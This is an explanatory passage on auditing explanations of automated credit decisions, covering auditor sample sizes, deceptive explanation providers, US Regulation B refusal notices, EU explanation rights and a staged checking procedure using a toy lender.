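### Auditors who cannot run the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied an auditor with much less access. The auditor receives a random sample of inputs, along with the model's decision on each one and the provider's explanation of it, but cannot run the model. Rejected job applicants who pool their letters would be in roughly this position. An explanation's local loss is how often its simple rule disagrees with the model within the explanation's region. The auditor tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is above a chosen threshold γ.

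To test one explanation, the auditor looks for other people in the sample who fall within its region and counts how often the rule gets their decisions wrong. This only works if the sample contains such people. Write λ for the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region covers, ε₁ for the accepted relative error in the threshold and ε₂ for the accepted error in the estimated share. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved two bounds on the sample size n:

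too few: n ≤ c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) ), where ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂

enough: n of the order of 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²), ignoring logarithmic factors

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants. If the sample is smaller than the first bound, every auditing procedure will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and explanation method. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ.

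In a sample of 10,000 letters, each letter shares its region with about 100 others if every region covers 1% of applicants. If every region covers one applicant in a million, about 99% of the letters share their region with no others in the sample, and the remaining 100 or so typically share it with one.

Pooling those 100 neighbours would give a rough estimate of the average local loss, but not of the share of bad explanations. Suppose one method's rules are wrong for 5% of the people in every region, while another's are wrong for almost everyone in 5% of the regions and right in the rest. In both cases, about five of the 100 neighbours contradict the rule. The auditor can distinguish the two methods only by finding several people in the same region. The proof of the first bound uses the same idea, with models that an auditor cannot tell apart with too few data points per region.

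The region an explanation covers can be very small when inputs have many features. In one example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite on the other two. Each explanation is a ball around the input with a linear rule inside it. A large ball also includes part of the middle sphere, and a flat boundary cannot follow that sphere's curve. For any point on the outer sphere, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the ball covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. That limit is one ninth of the data for d = 3 and about one part in 1.2 billion for d = 20.

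Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. This conclusion is stronger than their theorem, which concerns the worst case and assumes that at least one feature varies continuously. They acknowledge that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features. The toy lender would also be easy to audit, since it has only eight kinds of applicant.

An auditor who is allowed to run the model can generate 59 realistic inputs inside one anchor's region and run the model on each. If every decision matches, the anchor's precision is above 95% at 95% confidence, however small the region is. Testing 300 random letters this way takes 17,700 runs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also see more access as the only solution, but they leave open what kind an auditor would need.

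### Comparing people who got the same explanation

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, proposed an audit that compares people with identical explanations instead of people in the same region. They defined two measures:

consistency at x = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for x′ drawn from inputs that receive the same explanation as x

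sufficiency at x = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for x′ drawn from inputs to which x's explanation applies

Both are scores for one explanation, and averaging either one over inputs gives a score for the method. For an anchor, sufficiency is the same as precision.

The consistency audit works only if explanations recur. If every letter names two of 20 factors, there are 190 possible letters, and a sample of 10,000 contains each about 53 times on average. Attributions with several decimal places may never recur. Dasgupta and colleagues show that verification is impossible if the explanations do not compress the inputs at all. A provider that gives more detailed explanations can therefore be harder to audit for consistency.

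Perfect consistency is also weak evidence of faithfulness. SHAP explanations are automatically consistent because their attributions add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two people with the same attributions must have the same output. Refusal letters are also perfectly consistent, because the lender sends them only to people it refuses. Everyone who receives a particular letter therefore got the same decision, even if the letter is nonsense.

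An auditor can expose bad letters by testing whether the stated reason is sufficient for refusal, but this requires records of accepted applicants as well as the refusal letters. Suppose the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.50 and blames a missed payment whenever a refused applicant has one. The records of accepted applicants would show that the lender approves people whose only problem is a missed payment.

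### Providers who choose their explanations

A provider can hide how its model makes decisions even when it uses a validated explanation method. Dylan Slack and colleagues built deceptive systems that detect the synthetic inputs generated by LIME and SHAP and send them to a harmless model, while real cases go to a model that uses race. The explanation method runs as designed but describes the harmless model. Its earlier test results are still correct, but they came from models that were not built to deceive.

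A provider can also pick the explanation it likes best without changing the model. In 2022, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued that explanations produced after the fact are unsuitable when provider and recipient have opposing interests, because reasonable methods and settings give different explanations and there is no agreed right answer for choosing between them. Suppose a lender has five defensible settings, each of which leaves an embarrassing factor out of the stated reasons for 20% of applicants. If the omissions are independent, the lender can keep the factor out of 67% of its letters by running all five settings and picking one for each applicant.

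Validating all five settings would not prevent this. Settings are part of method E, so running all five and keeping the most convenient result is a sixth method, which no one has validated.

An auditor can make such choices harder by requiring the provider to register its method, settings and model version in advance and to log every random seed. Rerunning the method on a random sample of cases should then reproduce the letters exactly. A mismatch would expose a provider that picked its explanations or made them up, but this check would not expose Slack's models, because a rerun would produce the same misleading explanation. For those, the auditor has to examine the model's decisions on real cases, for instance by comparing applicants who are alike in everything but race.

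### One person with one letter

X can check whether the facts in the letter are true. If it mentions a missed payment and X has never missed one, X can dispute the record without knowing anything about the model. But X cannot tell whether the stated factors were the reasons for the refusal, because that requires running the model. If X and other refused applicants pool their letters, they face the same problem as the auditor, and people who complain are also not a random sample.

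A loan applicant's most useful request is for the lender to rerun the model with specified changes to the application, such as a higher income and a longer credit history. Whether the lender has to agree depends on the law.

### Refusal notices in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the interpretation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

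These requirements apply to each explanation, so X's letter can still be inaccurate even if ten thousand letters are accurate on average. The interpretation also covers the method of selecting reasons. It does not require a particular method, but gives two examples and accepts any other that produces substantially similar results. One example selects the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The other uses the average for all applicants.

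The two examples can produce different letters. Both require a separate score for each factor, so income and credit history, which share the OR in the toy model, must count as one factor. At a cut-off of 0.50, the accepted applicants closest to the cut-off are those whose only problem is a missed payment. Y does no worse on payments than they do, so Y's letter would list only the combined income and credit history factor. If the three problems are independent and each affects half of all applicants, Y does worse than the overall average by 0.125 on the combined factor and by 0.10 on payments, so a letter with two reasons would list both.

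Shanklin and colleagues examine the same choice in the Wells Fargo researchers' procedure, which compares each applicant with an approved reference profile. They argue for a reference close to the standard for approval, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused instead of accepting and should show applicants where they fell short. The procedure allows this, but the researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. For the toy lender, moving the baseline to an applicant with only a missed payment reduces Y's third Shapley value from 0.20 to 0 and leaves the first two at 0.50 and 0. That seems right for Y's refusal, since clearing the missed payment alone would leave Y at 0.60.

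Shanklin and colleagues find less support for how the procedure treats interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a letter with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would not prompt the applicant to check it.

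Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail for X, whose income and credit history would both get 0. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose a replacement, but they say anyone who uses the Shapley ranking has to explain why shares of a joint effect should decide what a notice discloses. This is a criticism of the method, since the calculation for each applicant is correct.

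On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). In the first circular, issued in 2022, the CFPB had said that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. The second, issued in 2023, was about its sample forms. Together they covered how lenders choose reasons and what each notice contains. The CFPB gave general grounds for the withdrawal, including a wish to reduce compliance burdens and its plans for less enforcement, and did not criticise either circular specifically. Regulation B and its official interpretation still apply.

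The CFPB then amended the regulation itself on 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removes the "effects test" and provides that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning policies that harm a protected group without a legitimate business reason. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Two organisations challenged it in court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

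This rule concerns the effects of a lending policy across groups, not X's letter or the method that produced it. No single letter could reveal those effects, and Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule left the notice requirement in place. On 1 May 2026, the CFPB made another change that matters more for auditing explanations. It removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Outsiders could have used those data to compare the stated reasons for many refusals at once.

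### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company may be able to meet this requirement by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

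The judgment covers both the single result and the general process behind it. However, the "procedure" is the one that produces the credit assessment, not an explanation method, and the Court did not say how to validate explanation methods.

The Court's suggestion about changes to the data could also mislead X if the lender reported the effect of each change separately. The lender would tell X that a higher income leaves the score at 0.80, that a longer credit history does too, and that clearing the missed payment lowers it to 0.60. All three statements are true, but X could conclude from them that there is no way to get a loan. The lender would also need to tell X that a higher income and a longer credit history together lower the score to 0.30.

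*EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the Act also gives people a right to ask the deployer, the organisation using an AI system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect the person and involve a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The right covers explanations of individual decisions, and Article 86 sets no standard for explanation methods. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so the GDPR may take priority for many automated credit decisions.

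It is not entirely clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed parts of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the exceptions do not name Article 86. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, as does the provider's duty to give deployers the information they need to explain a system. So although the right formally applies already, a lender could argue until December 2027 that it does not yet have a high-risk system to explain.

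### A staged procedure

Whatever the law requires, a lender can combine evidence about its method with evidence about each letter:

1. Decide exactly what the letter claims and what the applicant will use it for.
2. Screen explanation methods on the kinds of cases that will receive letters, including rare ones, and fix the settings.
3. Check the claim on the model for every explanation with serious consequences.
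4. Withhold explanations that fail, and use a fallback chosen in advance.
5. Record the error rates for different groups of applicants.

Suppose the lender wants applicants to know what stood between them and a loan. It decides that a letter claims two things: that it would have accepted the applicant without the named problems, and that removing only some of them would not have been enough. (This goes beyond what Regulation B requires.) With a cut-off of 0.50 and Shapley values measured from the original baseline, its letters do as follows:

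| Refused applicant | Reasons named | Score without any of them | Lowest score if only some are removed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: all three problems | Income, credit history | 0.30 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Income and credit history | Income, credit history | 0.10 | 0.60 | Pass |
| Y: income and missed payment | Income, missed payment | 0.10 | 0.30 | Fail |
| Credit history and missed payment | Credit history, missed payment | 0.10 | 0.30 | Fail |
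| Income only | Income | 0.10 | – | Pass |
| Credit history only | Credit history | 0.10 | – | Pass |

Y's letter fails because a higher income alone would bring Y's score down to 0.30, so the missed payment did not prevent approval. If the six kinds of refused applicant are equally common, a third of the letters fail. That is too many to treat as isolated cases, so the lender should reconsider the method. If the lender changes the baseline to an applicant with only a missed payment and names only factors with positive values, all six kinds of letter pass.

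The check needs at most three runs per letter, one with both named problems removed and one for each problem removed alone. Checking 10,000 letters takes at most 30,000 runs. A pass supports only the claim the lender chose to test.

A lender that withholds an explanation must still respond, because Regulation B requires it to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. For the toy model, the lender could instead search all combinations of changes for the smallest one that leads to acceptance. For a larger model, a loan officer with permission to run the model might review the case. The lender should not try one method after another until a letter passes, since that would let it choose its explanations again.

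The error rates should include mistakes that the routine check misses. To find them, the lender can run a more expensive test on a random sample of letters that passed. It needs these results to judge how much to trust a pass on the next letter.

Lenders may have difficulty dividing applicants into groups, because Regulation B limits the collection of information about some protected characteristics. Where a lender has the information, such as age, it should also count the explanations it withheld for each group. If it withholds 2% of explanations for older applicants and 10% for younger ones, the letters it sends could be equally accurate for both groups even though younger applicants wait for a replacement five times as often.
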